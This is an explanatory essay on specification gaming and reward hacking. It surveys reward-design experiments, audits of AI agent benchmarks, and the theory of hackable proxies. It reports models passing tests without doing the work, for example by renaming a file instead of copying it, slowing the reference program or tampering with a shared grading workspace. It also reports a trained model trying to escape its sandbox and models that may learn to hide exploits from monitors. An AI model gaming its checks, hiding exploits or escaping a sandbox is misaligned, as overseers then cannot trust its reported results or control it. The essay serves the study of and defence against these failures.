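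Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments that models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Several of Anthropic's publicly available models misbehaved less in the same simulations. So the repairs seem to have helped a good deal, although Anthropic has an interest in saying so. In a later assessment, Anthropic tentatively credited updated training environments with a further improvement, but added that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

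### Whether repairs converge

Several of these designers eventually succeeded. Ofria's third version worked, GenProg's makers got their repaired programs, and the Qwen team's blocking rule worked on inspection. Punch's collaboration ended before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. Many first repairs have also worked, as far as anyone has reported, including shuffling the food and poison, checking the style of messages in Gaia2, and rewording the airline's policy.

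Nobody can estimate a rate from these stories, because collections of anecdotes favour funny failures. However, Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers normally publish the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, which hides earlier attempts, including failed repairs.

It is possible to say what convergence would require. Suppose the optimiser can reach $n$ loopholes at the start, and that for every one the designer closes, $r$ new ones come within reach on average. The expected number of repairs is then

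$$n + nr + nr^2 + \dots = \frac{n}{1 - r} \qquad \text{for } r < 1$$

With four loopholes, the designer should expect eight repairs if $r = 0.5$ and 40 if $r = 0.9$. Once $r$ reaches 1, the expected number has no limit. Nobody has measured $r$ for any real system, but the cases suggest what raises or lowers it.

A repair that measures the intended result more directly tends to lower $r$, because it blocks exploits that nobody has thought of yet. Ofria's last rule did this. Excluding one bad result, as the physicists did with coinciding atoms, leaves the rest of the model as unreliable as before. Designers cannot always make the first kind of repair, because the result they want may be too hard to measure.

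A more capable optimiser raises $r$ even if the designer makes no mistakes, because it can find existing loopholes that a weaker one would miss. The Qwen team saw new hacks appear as its model became more capable during a single training run. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, describe going back and forth between detecting hacks, preventing them and watching for new ones. They argue that environments get harder to secure as models improve and the environments become more realistic. Ofria's organisms lived in a small closed world, which probably helped him. In experiments on coding problems, Deng and colleagues also found that a model that rarely uses a loophole before training may quickly learn to exploit it once training starts. An absence of hacks just after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair will hold.

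Penalising exploits that a monitor detects carries a further risk, because training then also rewards exploits that the monitor misses. Deng and colleagues warn that models may learn to disguise what they are doing, and Anthropic says it adapted its new training monitor to avoid encouraging this. If a model learns to hide its exploits, the repairs will seem complete when they are not. Ofria's first test had this fault. Its results showed no organism replicating any faster, and he discovered the fault only because he was also recording replication rates outside the test.

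## How often designers miss loopholes

Every case so far is an exploit that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. When Lehman and colleagues asked digital-evolution mailing lists for anecdotes, researchers whose fitness functions had worked as planned had nothing to send. A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), adds 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them new accounts by the researchers involved. It mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will misbehave and includes behaviour that researchers came across while working on something else. Its anecdotes are therefore closer to ordinary research, but they were still selected for being surprising, and some, such as AlphaGo's famous move, were not failures.

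Such lists prove that designers miss loopholes but not how often, since 26 anecdotes could come from a hundred projects or a hundred thousand. Estimating the rate requires a set of objectives picked before anyone knew which ones were faulty, and few studies have one. The most direct of these studies is a small experiment in which people wrote objectives for the study itself. Several audits from 2026 are much larger, but they examined objectives that other people had already put into use.

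### Thirty reward functions for one small task

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, had 30 people write reward functions for the same task and then worked out what each function rewarded. The task is to keep a simulated agent fed for as many steps as possible on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls in between. The agent has 200 steps, and on each step it can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten. It cannot eat while thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

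Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings. One correct answer was to reward only the aim, with 1 whenever the agent is fed and 0 otherwise, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. But 97% of participants shaped their rewards, for example by rewarding the agent for not being thirsty.

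Booth and colleagues computed the best behaviour under each function directly, and called the function valid if that behaviour kept the agent fed for as long as the best behaviour under the plain aim. Because they did not train agents on the functions, a failure is a fault in the objective rather than in the learning. Of the 30 functions, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, and 14 (47%) were valid when they were as far apart as possible. The instructions asked for a function that works wherever the food and water are, so the lower figure is the real pass rate. With so few people, the true rate for designers like these could plausibly be from 30% to 64%.

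The function that a participant known as P23 handed in shows how a plausible set of numbers can go wrong.

| State of the agent | The plain aim | P23's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |

P23 ranked the states sensibly, but an agent that stands at the water and drinks forever is hungry and not thirsty, so it earns about 0.5 per step for never eating. Suppose instead that it fetches food $k$ steps away. It walks there at 0.5 per step, eats at 1.0 per step until it gets thirsty, which takes ten steps on average, and walks back at −0.05 per step. Its average reward per step is

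$$\frac{0.5k + 10 - 0.05k}{2k + 10}$$

which is 0.71 when the food is 3 steps away and 0.50 when it is 9 steps away, the shortest and longest distances on P23's grid. At 9 steps, fetching food earns no more than staying put.

This simplification assumes that the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food. On a nine-step walk, it gets thirsty 61% of the time and has to go back to drink before it can eat. With the wasted trips included, fetching food earns about 0.62 per step at the short distance and 0.39 at the long one. Staying at the water earns between 0.45 and 0.5, depending on whether the agent can become thirsty on a step when it drinks. Both versions of the calculation ignore discounting and the 200-step limit. The rough result agrees with Booth and colleagues, who found by exact methods that P23's function was valid with food and water in adjacent corners, but that the best policy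 was to stay hungry when the two were far apart.

P23 also described this flaw. Participants spoke aloud as they worked, and P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. P23's final function contains that reward, though it is unclear whether the remark came before or after the final choice. P23 was at least thinking about how rewards add up over time, which only 30% of participants mentioned. Most (83%) judged how good each state was and assigned numbers accordingly. Booth and colleagues think the invalid functions came mainly from neglecting how rewards accumulate.

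The participants had more information than a designer who only reads an objective, because they had to train at least three agents, could watch the results, and tried an average of 4.1 reward functions. But the locations of the food and water changed at random with each new agent. A third of the possible placements put the two in opposite corners, so someone who trained only three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing them in opposite corners.

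Watching agents learn can also mislead designers. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked them by how well the agents did. When they changed the learning rate or the discounting, the new ranking bore almost no relation to the old one. The participants had the same problem. Of the 22 who tried several functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm than the one they submitted.

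The 47% may not apply to other designers or tasks. The participants were seven advanced undergraduates, 22 graduate students and one postdoctoral researcher, all with some training in reinforcement learning. They had an hour, and would get a ten-dollar bonus if their agent did well. Professionals with a week would presumably do better, but professional tasks are rarely this simple. Only 4 of the first 12 participants wrote a reward function that worked everywhere on a grid of 36 squares, so Booth and colleagues cut the grid to 16 squares for the rest, and 10 of 18 succeeded. The participants also knew exactly what they wanted and could have written it down as the reward, which is seldom possible in practice.

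Little is known about how often reward functions fail in real projects, but there is some evidence about how people write them. Booth and colleagues cite a survey by Knox and others of published research on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Every publication in that survey reported that the reward was designed by trial and error. Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners themselves, and 92% had designed their latest reward function that way.

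Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used the same hungry and thirsty agent to test a remedy. They asked 11 practitioners to choose among ready-made reward functions, with and without a score for how closely each function's ranking of whole runs agreed with a person's ranking of them. The practitioners chose a function that led to good behaviour 41% more often when they saw the score.

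A driving example from the same paper illustrates such a comparison. Suppose a safe trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Each number looks reasonable, and the penalty for a crash is five times the reward for a safe trip. But a driver who crashes one time in ten scores $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$ on average, which ranks above staying parked. Few people would agree with that ranking, and people would probably notice it sooner in a list of ranked runs than in the three numbers.

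### One audit of 1,860 tasks, counted three times

The larger studies look for loopholes in objectives already in use. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) took 1,860 tasks, each with its own tests, from five public benchmarks for AI agents that work at a computer's command line. They gave models the tasks and told them to look for ways to pass the tests without doing the work. Over 40,000 attempts produced 395 suspicious tasks, and a second, more thorough round confirmed 331 of them as hackable, meaning that an agent could pass without solving the task.

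Two later papers with some of the same authors report different totals. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) found 323 of 1,968 tasks hackable, or 16%. Their denominator is larger because it counts twice any task that belongs to two benchmarks. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found 409 of 1,860 hackable, or 22%. The counts differ most for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which developers widely use to compare models. Zhong and colleagues found 13 of its 89 tasks hackable, while Zeng and colleagues found 47.

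All three papers report the same 3,632 successful hacks by the same three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4), so their figures are not independent. The two later papers both count 238 hackable tasks in a benchmark called SETA, but for the other four benchmarks one counts 85 and the other 171. The gap may come from differences in how strictly hacks were confirmed or in how overlapping tasks were merged. A cautious reading puts the overall rate between 16% and 22% and gives little weight to either figure for Terminal-Bench 2.0.

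The overall rate has another weakness as evidence about human foresight, because 1,376 of the 1,860 tasks come from SETA, which generates its tasks automatically. Of the other 484 tasks, 18% or 35% were hackable, depending on which of the later counts is right.

The attackers could not read the tests, so they had to guess what the tests might not check. An AI judge classed 75% of the 4,848 passing runs as hacks rather than honest solutions. People checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no mistakes, though the error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

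Most of the hacks were simple. In 2,243 of the 3,632, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but did no meaningful work. One task asked for a script that copies a disk image, and an agent wrote one that only gave the existing file a second name. The tests checked that the "copy" existed and matched the original byte for byte. Nobody had thought to require a separate copy, much as nobody at Lincoln Laboratory had required a sorted list to contain the original numbers.

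### One oversight, five hundred tasks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, audited whole benchmarks instead of separate tasks. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, search it for eight known kinds of flaw, and build an exploit. To count, an exploit must run through the benchmark's official procedure and use only what a model under test could see and do. BenchJack reported 219 separate flaws across ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found a working exploit for every benchmark. On nine of them, the exploit got a near-perfect score without solving any task.

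Terminal-Bench was among the nine, so nearly all of its 89 tasks were hackable by this method, compared with 13 or 47 in the task-by-task audit. The counts differ mainly because BenchJack looks for weaknesses in the parts of a benchmark that all its tasks share. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the grader accepted test results produced in a workspace that the agent had been free to alter. That one flaw affected almost all of its 500 tasks. Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in its benchmark.

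This makes the miss rate hard to define, because it depends on whether one counts tasks or design decisions. The designers of SWE-bench Verified missed a loophole in nearly every task, but they may have made only one serious mistake among dozens of sound decisions. Nobody has counted the sound decisions. The ten benchmarks were also not a random sample. Wang and colleagues picked well-known ones that leading developers use regularly or that had recently appeared, and many people had probably examined the well-known ones already.

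An earlier round of the same project suggests how much an audit's findings depend on the effort behind it. In April, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported that the team's exploits covered 73% of OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. The paper that followed in May reported more than 90%.

### Work done correctly, with something extra

Those audits looked for ways to pass without doing the task. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, asked whether an agent could do the task, make an additional change nobody had requested, and still pass. Abrich made one deliberate edit to each of several correct solutions and checked the stored data separately before the benchmark's grader evaluated the result.

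AppWorld tests agents on simulated everyday apps. One task is to send payment requests to colleagues who have not paid their share of a dinner. If the agent sends one colleague the same request twice, it still passes, because the tests match requests to people without counting them. Abrich repeated the last change in 48 tasks built from 16 templates. The repetition had no effect in 11 templates, and the tests caught it in three. They missed it in the other two, which cover six tasks.

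In WorkArena, agents fill in business forms in a web browser. Abrich edited runs so that they filled in an extra field. When the grader ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 edited runs that Abrich could verify. Another 48 planned comparisons failed for technical reasons. When the grader ran after every field, it caught many of the extra entries but missed text entered last.

The graders were much better at checking the requested work. In AppWorld, they rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had left something out or entered a wrong value. In WorkArena, they rejected 84 of 93 such runs, and the other nine were harmless because the missing value was already the default.

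In both benchmarks, someone had foreseen this kind of loophole. AppWorld's guide for task authors recommends counting new records, but the two templates lacked this check. Adding it closed the loophole without failing any correct run. WorkArena's makers had written a script to detect changes to other fields, but it stored its record in the web page, so the record was lost when submitting the form loaded a new page.

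Abrich wrote the edits after reading the graders' code and says that the numbers do not estimate how common such loopholes are. But the errors do occur in practice. In 29 of AppWorld's own baseline runs, agents sent the same payment request twice (those runs failed for other reasons or were caught). A system that trained on the dinner task would get full reward with or without the duplicate, so training would not discourage it.

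### Wrong repairs that passed

Developers who train coding models by reinforcement learning often use a software project's tests as the reward. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often such tests accept a wrong repair. An attacking model tried to write repairs that would pass the tests without fixing the reported bug. Rajan ran each repair that passed alongside the reference repair and counted a task as hackable only if the two behaved differently on some input. This comparison mattered because when Rajan did not show the attacker the reference repair, 31% of its passing "exploits" were that repair.

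| Benchmark | Attacker | Hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 5.5, per run | 28 or 29 of 49 (58%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 5.5, three runs combined | 35 of 49 (71%) |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | Single attempt | 23 of 100 |
| DeepSWE | Single attempt | 9 of 112 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Single attempt | 2 of 62 |
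| Terminal-Bench-Science | Agent acting as attacker | 0 of 61 |

The 49 tasks were the first in the benchmark's order, apart from one that would not run, and came from only two projects, so they are not a random sample. "Behaves differently" is also a broad standard, since two good repairs may differ on inputs the bug report doesn't describe. If only differences on inputs described in the bug report count, the rate drops to 8% for the weaker attacker and 22% for the stronger one. Still, the rates varied from 0 to 71%, and the scientific tasks held up against an attacker that was free to experiment, so it is possible to write an objective without an easily found loophole.

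Rajan then looked at repairs by agents in ordinary work, with no instruction to cheat. SWE-smith is a collection of tasks and agent records that its makers used to train a coding model, keeping only records in which the final repair passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these repairs, all with different text from the reference repair. Of these, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference on a case that the bug report described. Most of those differences were harmless, such as a different order or format. An AI reviewer judged 60 of the 873 repairs (6.9%) to be wrong, and other AI reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person labelled the repairs. In two other collections, the rates were 5.4% and 2.3%.

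One of the wrong repairs made an exception for the exact value the test checked. Another detected the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table. Some were much less contrived, such as a component that loaded only 400 of the 589 modules it should have.

On SWE-bench Verified, an attacker looking for loopholes found them in 22% to 58% of the tasks per run. In the three collections of ordinary repairs, where agents were just trying to pass the tests, the AI reviewers judged between 2.3% and 10.5% of the repairs wrong. Both rates reflect flaws in the tests, but the second is closer to what training on such data would reinforce. The people who wrote the original tests were mostly checking their own projects and did not know that the tests would later serve as a reward.

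### What repairs achieved

Some auditors also tried to fix the loopholes they found, and their results measure repair better than the anecdotes do. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark once, which stopped nearly all the old exploits. But when they ran BenchJack again on the patched versions, only four of the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to basic design, since patches can do little when the agent and the grader share a workspace. On four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair cut the hackable share from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on two of them.

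Zhong and colleagues automated the process with three models. One attacks the grader, one patches it, and one tries to solve the task honestly, to rule out patches that block legitimate work. On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips, a stronger model's success rate at cheating fell from 76% to 0%. KernelBench tasks all use the same grader, so a repair made for one can protect the rest. On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where each task has its own tests, the rate fell only from 39% to 17%.

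Zeng and colleagues first moved the grader into a separate workspace and then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. They tested the result on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that made the repairs. Before any change, Opus 5 cheated successfully in 70% of attempts. Separating the workspaces reduced this to 30%, and the repairs reduced it further to 12%. The share of honest attempts that passed fell only from 93% to 91%.

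An attacker that can read the grader's code is a harder test. With that access, Opus 5 succeeded in 96% of attempts after the separation, 77% after two rounds of repair, 73% after five, 67% after ten and 63% after fifteen. The first two rounds removed 19 percentage points and the last five only 4, and loopholes remained when the repairing model stopped. The benchmark had become much safer against attackers that cannot see the code, which is the normal situation in training or testing, but the slowing progress is discouraging for anyone hoping to reach an objective with no loopholes.

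Repairs can also cause honest solutions to fail. When Zeng and colleagues removed the checks that protect honest solutions, the pass rate for honest attempts fell from 91% to 71%. Rajan found that 62% of new tests written by a language model rejected the reference repair. An AI judge classified seven hackable tasks as repaired, but only one had been fixed.

Human review has also helped, but it has missed some loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version in which 28 of the 89 tasks were changed after community review. Rajan found four wrong solutions among 142 that had passed on the older version's public leaderboard, and the revision had fixed none of the flaws that let them pass. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks, which took engineers 404 hours. The 23 hackable tasks in Rajan's sample of 100 come from the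 repaired version.

### What nobody predicted and what nobody found

No audit asked the designers what they had expected. When a test accepts a fake copy of a disk image, its designer may have missed the possibility, or may have thought of it and decided that no honest agent would do it. GenProg's makers knowingly accepted loopholes, and some benchmark designers may have done so too. Many of these benchmarks date from a time when agents rarely tried to cheat, and trusting the agent may have seemed reasonable in a grader used only for measurement. The audits therefore count the loopholes that remained, which is an upper limit on how many of those loopholes the designers failed to foresee. Booth and colleagues came closer to measuring foresight, since their participants had every reason to submit a function that worked.

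Every audit also undercounts, because it includes only the loopholes its attackers found. In Rajan's results, at least 35 of the 49 tasks were hackable, but Claude Sonnet 4 found only 11 of them, so it missed at least two thirds. An auditor with only that model would have reported that 22% of the tasks were hackable, with no way of knowing that the figure was too low.

Zhong and colleagues describe one loophole of this kind. KernelBench scores a program by dividing the running time of a reference program by the running time of the agent's own. An agent can raise that ratio by making its program faster or by making the reference slower. In 49 attempts on one task, attackers who could not read the grader never tried slowing the reference. Attackers who could read it did so successfully twice, once with a reported speedup of 93,862 times. An attacker could think of this without seeing the code,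 since it follows from the definition of a ratio. But if an attacker has a 1% chance of thinking of it on each attempt, 49 attempts will miss it 61% of the time.

A training run can leave a loophole undiscovered in the same way. Lyu and colleagues trained a model against the specially trained judge that often accepted a single opening brace as a correct answer. In this run they had not taught the model any worthless answers beforehand. Only five of its 76,800 answers over 300 training steps took one of the worthless forms. The model never learned to exploit the judge, so anyone watching the run would have had no reason to doubt the objective.

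Even models that had learned the worthless answers did not always exploit them. Lyu and colleagues ran the same four judges on easy and on hard problems, 12 runs each. Models began exploiting the answers in seven of the runs on hard problems and in none of those on easy ones. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem, so an undeserved reward affects training strongly when the honest attempts fail and weakly when most of them succeed. A designer could train on easy problems without seeing the exploit, then see it appear on harder ones with the judge and its instructions unchanged.

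## Why reading an objective does not reveal what it rewards

Participants in Booth and colleagues' feeding experiment wrote their own reward functions of only four numbers each. About half still misjudged what their functions would reward when food and water were far apart. They could see the whole function, so missing information about it cannot explain the mistake. Several separate obstacles can keep someone who knows a reward function from knowing what it rewards, and no single one explains every case.

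### Consequences that nobody worked out

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wrote that machines surprised him very often, which he blamed on skipping or rushing his calculations. He might assume that the voltage at one point was the same as at another, then forget the assumption by the time the experiment was over. He was responding to the view that a machine can never surprise anyone. Some people had drawn this conclusion from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

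Turing attributed the belief that machines cannot surprise people to the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. He called this assumption very useful in many circumstances. A person who knows the rule for long multiplication knows enough to find 7,919 × 6,841, but still has to work out the answer.

This account fits the falling creatures, the circling bicycle and the stopwatch around part of a program well, since there is no record of anyone doing the short calculations that would have shown the problem. Other cases are more like Turing's example of the voltages, which turns on a forgotten assumption. A designer can reason correctly from such an assumption and still get the wrong answer. Popov and colleagues inferred that a raised brick must be in the arm's grip, and Feldt's fitness function relied on the recorded force on the aircraft being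 the real one.

Turing also accepted that nobody can write rules of conduct for every situation. In his example, a driver who has a rule to stop at red and go at green meets a faulty light that shows both. Stopping seems safest, but it may cause another problem later. The airline policy that Claude Opus 4.5 got around had much the same weakness, because the loophole came from two clauses in combination.

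### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that a machine can produce things nobody has put into it, and that its makers cannot always control it. Many people believed the opposite. His main evidence was a program that played draughts and adjusted its own strategy from the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

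That person was Arthur Samuel of IBM, who replied in the same journal in September. He insisted that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified.

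The two positions are more compatible than they sound. Wiener granted that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but he argued that they may not understand it in time to prevent harm. Samuel's argument is about where a machine's behaviour comes from, and it can be entirely right without helping a designer foresee that behaviour. The bicycle's circling followed from a bonus that Randløv and Alstrøm had written, so in Samuel's sense they had put it in, but they still had to discover that the bonus rewarded it.

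Samuel's exception for malfunctions does not cover the simulator bugs either. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, caused by a mechanical or electrical fault, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine works properly but produces a false result. Feldt's overflow was an error of conclusion, because the computer followed its instructions exactly and reported a force of zero.

Wiener's examples read like early cases of specification gaming. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games could win "on points" at the cost of national survival if the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. In both examples, the danger comes partly from the objective and partly from the delay in recognizing the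 problem. Wiener argued that people can prevent such disasters only if their understanding of a machine keeps pace with its performance. OpenAI's slow hunt for the source of the goblins is a mild example of understanding lagging behind performance.

Samuel had not changed his mind when he wrote *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, comments in a file dated 1981. He judged that Wiener's fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. That judgment concerns how much harm computers had done by then, not whether programmers can foresee what their programs will do. Samuel also pointed out that Wiener's own foresight had been poor, since in 1952 Wiener had thought computers incapable of information processing, which became one of their main uses.

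### What undecidability does and does not imply

Lehman and colleagues explain why algorithms surprise the people who write them by citing a result from theoretical computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running the program. The best-known result of this kind is Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will ever stop on that input.

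No checker can find the loopholes in every possible task. For any program $P$, we can build a task in which a system can either do honest work for 1 point or press a button that starts $P$ and gives 2 points if $P$ ever stops. Pressing the button is a loophole exactly when $P$ stops. A checker that worked on every task could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

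So nobody can build a universal loophole checker. But the theorem does not make any particular objective unpredictable. A short argument about neighbouring pairs proves that the sorting test has a loophole, with no need to run anything. The theorem also assumes that programs may run forever. If the task above ends after a million steps, a checker can run $P$ for that many steps and check the result.

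With a time limit and a finite memory, anyone could in principle work out what an objective rewards, and the obstacle becomes the amount of computation required. That varies enormously with the structure of the task. The agent in the feeding experiment picks one of six actions 200 times, which allows about $10^{155}$ sequences of actions. But the only things that matter at any step are which square it is on, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. On the 16-square grid that makes 64 situations, or 12,800 over 200 steps, which a computer can work through exactly. Nobody can do the same for a language model that writes code on a machine connected to the web.

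One part of the theory does match what auditors experience. A single working exploit proves that a loophole exists, but failed attempts, however many, usually cannot prove that there is none. A designer who wants a safe objective needs to show that no loophole exists, while an optimiser only has to find one.

### A million attempts and fifty ideas

An optimiser also tries far more behaviours than a person can imagine. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of stumbling on a certain exploit, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts finds it is

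$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose the chance $p$ that a single attempt finds the exploit is one in 100,000. An optimiser that makes a million attempts then has about a 99.995% chance of finding it. A designer who imagines 50 behaviours, drawn in the same way, has about a 0.05% chance. The optimiser's advantage in this comparison comes entirely from making 20,000 times as many attempts.

The comparison is unfair to designers because they can reason about an objective instead of guessing at random. Someone who reads KernelBench's formula can think of slowing the reference program without running anything. To have an even chance of naming the exploit with 50 ideas, a designer needs each idea to be right about 1.4% of the time, nearly 1,400 times as often as a blind attempt. For some loopholes, such as the one in the sorting test, that rate isn't hard to reach.

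For other loopholes, designers are less likely to find the exploit by reasoning than by blind sampling, because reasoning leads them towards sensible behaviour. The unspoken assumptions of the lens designers and geologists had this effect. A designer who considers only what a competent colleague might do will miss an absurd exploit, whether they come up with 50 ideas or 5,000.

The calculation also underestimates the optimiser, which does more than sample. Suppose an exploit has two parts, each of which turns up in one attempt in 100,000. A million independent attempts have only about one chance in 10,000 of producing both parts at once. But if the first part raises the score a little by itself, the optimiser keeps it while searching for the second. With half a million attempts for each part, it has an almost 99% chance of finding both. It loses this advantage if neither part raises the score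 without the other.

A model may find an exploit once without learning to use it. Lyu and colleagues saw a model give a few worthless answers in training, but it never began giving them regularly.

The amount of search best explains the absurd geology and the Q\*bert bug, but it explains the sorting program much less well. With its 2009 settings, GenProg tried at most 400 programs in a run, and 400 attempts would find a one-in-100,000 exploit only 0.4% of the time. If the Lincoln Lab run was about that size, programs that return nothing must have been fairly common among the candidates, and a vast search does not explain why the designers missed the loophole.

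### Two rewards that disagree somewhere

A designer might hope to avoid all this by writing an objective that is incomplete but harmless, one that leaves things out without ever preferring worse behaviour to better. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such an objective exists. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is what the designer writes down. A *policy* is a complete rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. Rewards 1 and 2 are *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

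$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Raising the proxy reward can lower the true reward if and only if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. In the first case, the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, with no element of chance.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Hackable? |
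|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

The last two rows have the same proxy, "one point per room". It becomes hackable when the kitchen's true value passes 2.5, the combined value of the other two rooms. Someone who read only the proxy could not tell which row described their situation. To tell, they would need to know fairly precisely how much they valued the kitchen.

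The first row is no longer safe if the robot may act at random. One policy always cleans only the attic, which is worth 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, which is worth 1.9 on the true reward but only 0.9 on the proxy, so the proxy ranks it below the first policy even though it is better.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, on the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards are hackable unless they rank every pair of policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also holds for any smaller set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a region in which every policy can vary slightly in every direction. Considering only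 policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, does not avoid the problem.

This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The weights are the rewards for those actions. In the cleaning example, the policy is three probabilities, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. The proxy is $p_1 + p_2$ and the true reward is $p_1 + p_2 + p_3$. Lowering $p_1$ by 0.1 and raising $p_3$ by 0.2 reduces the proxy by 0.1 but increases the true reward by 0.1. A trade like this is always possible when the two sets of weights point in different directions and the policy's probabilities can still go up or down.

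If the policies form a finite list, there may be no policy where the two rewards disagree. Skalse and colleagues showed that a finite list always allows some harmless proxy that differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in that proof. The result fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line, because two rewards must then agree completely, disagree completely or be constant.

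The same paper extends the argument from rewards to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if one policy does better than another in simulation but worse in reality, even though the reward is correct, as happened with Sims's swimming creatures. Such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. With simulators, even a finite set of policies does not guarantee that an imperfect but unexploitable simulator exists. The paper does derive a safe planning horizon under a relaxed definition of exploitability, so a slightly wrong simulator may still be good enough for short tasks.

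These theorems explain why designers should expect nearly every proxy to disagree with their aims somewhere, but they are weak evidence that the disagreement will matter. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it also counts policies that do worse on the proxy and better on the true aim. A proxy for washing dishes is hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, but no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues also write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Even when a robot does maximise the proxy, the failure can be fairly mild, as in the first row of the table, where the robot cleans the attic and the bedroom and may skip the kitchen.

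*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a designer would worry about. It considers proxies that are correlated with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Suppose the cleaning robot's base policy cleans each room half the time, which earns a true reward of 1.5 on average. Under this policy, a reward for cleaning only the attic has a correlation of 0.58 with the true reward, which might reassure a designer who checked. But a robot that cleans only the attic earns a true reward of 1, so this counts as hacking. Optimising a reward for cleaning both the attic and the bedroom earns at least 2, so this does not count as hacking.

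Optimising a proxy that ignores part of the aim can do much more harm. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising such a proxy can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. The result depends on further assumptions, including that each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the one before. It is consistent with the 23-metre lens, whose objective ignored size.

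### Larger networks and sudden changes

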